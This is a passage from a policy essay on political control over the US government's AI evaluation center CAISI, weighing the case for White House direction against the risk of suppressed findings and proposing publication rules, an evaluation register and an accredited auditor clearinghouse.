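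Changing a word is a much smaller matter than suppressing a result, because it doesn't alter any measurement. But it shows how little resistance NIST could offer. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and staff at NASA, another technical agency, felt pressure from the top. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal documents and recordings to describe NASA's rush to comply and its employees' concerns. A scientist who sees this may reasonably wonder how the same officials would react to an inconvenient test result.

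### The case for political control

The administration's supporters can argue that someone accountable to voters should direct CAISI, because it spends public money and helps decide which AI models the government trusts. They can also argue that earlier guidance was political, since Biden's order set NIST's agenda and deadlines, and the Risk Management Framework took a position on workforce diversity.

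There is also a practical argument for bringing CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration decides AI policy. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made this necessary, Reuters reports. If a test shows that a model can break into power companies, the people who have to respond should hear about it quickly. Others told the AP that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

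These arguments justify political control over what CAISI studies and how fast officials get the results, but not over the findings themselves or whether the public sees them. The point about Biden is partly right, but if the old framework contained too much politics, the remedy would be to review the whole text against evidence. The Action Plan just listed topics to delete.

Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. No altered finding seems to have come to light. The critics have stronger evidence that officials withhold information. The White House finished its framework for testing advanced models in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White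 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to give key documents on the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

CAISI was never legally independent, so critics can overstate how much has changed. It is part of NIST, which is in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire. The White House arrangement matters because it could bypass NIST's director and internal scientific review, which used to separate the people running a test from those with a political interest in the result.

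### A legal charter

The House bill to establish CAISI by statute would make the center harder to close or rename. For scientific independence, though, the important part of any charter is its rules on publication.

Congress has written such rules before. The 1977 law that created the Energy Information Administration, the government's source of energy statistics, lets the agency's head publish technical reports without needing any other official to approve their substance. A 2002 law on building failures requires NIST's investigators to issue a public report within 90 days of completing an investigation. A similar rule for CAISI could let it withhold dangerous details, as long as it published a summary and gave Congress the rest.

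A fixed term for the director may help less than a publication schedule announced in advance. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump still fired one in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. The bureau kept publishing its figures on the dates it had announced.

Recent court decisions limit what Congress can do to protect agencies' independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says two Supreme Court cases, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. *Slaughter* arose from Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Courts are probably less likely to strike down duties to publish than restrictions on firing people.

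At little cost, CAISI could also keep a public register of every evaluation it begins, with the model's name and the date. Medical researchers register trials for the same reason, so that others can notice when results are not published. In the example of the 20 models, readers would see 20 entries and only ten reports. Some developers would object to listing unreleased models, but CAISI could delay those entries until release.

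### Outside assessors and a clearinghouse

Outside assessors could check CAISI's work or do some of it. Mingyan Liu has proposed that federally funded research centers review the NSA's judgments, and the same approach could extend to CAISI's unpublished tests. Foreign partners offer another check, because American officials would find it harder to suppress a result that a second government also held. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, took part in the Kimi K3 evaluation. This check works only for tests that both governments agree to share.

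The Federation's proposal, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, would rely on private auditors under federal oversight. Congress would create a clearinghouse that sets minimum standards for auditors of AI models and accredits those that meet them. Developers that opt in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would assign an auditor to each job so that developers couldn't choose their own.

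The last step is the most valuable because an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and assignment by a third party removes much of that reason. The fees would also bring in money that doesn't depend on the yearly budget, a kind of funding CAISI can't count on.

Voluntary participation is the weak point, because developers that expected a bad report could stay out, as they can with NIST's own shared evaluations. If a few large companies paid most of the fees, they could threaten to leave over standards they disliked. If the president appointed the people who run the clearinghouse, an administration could influence which auditors got accredited, although it would have more trouble controlling the reports of a dozen separate firms than those of one small center.
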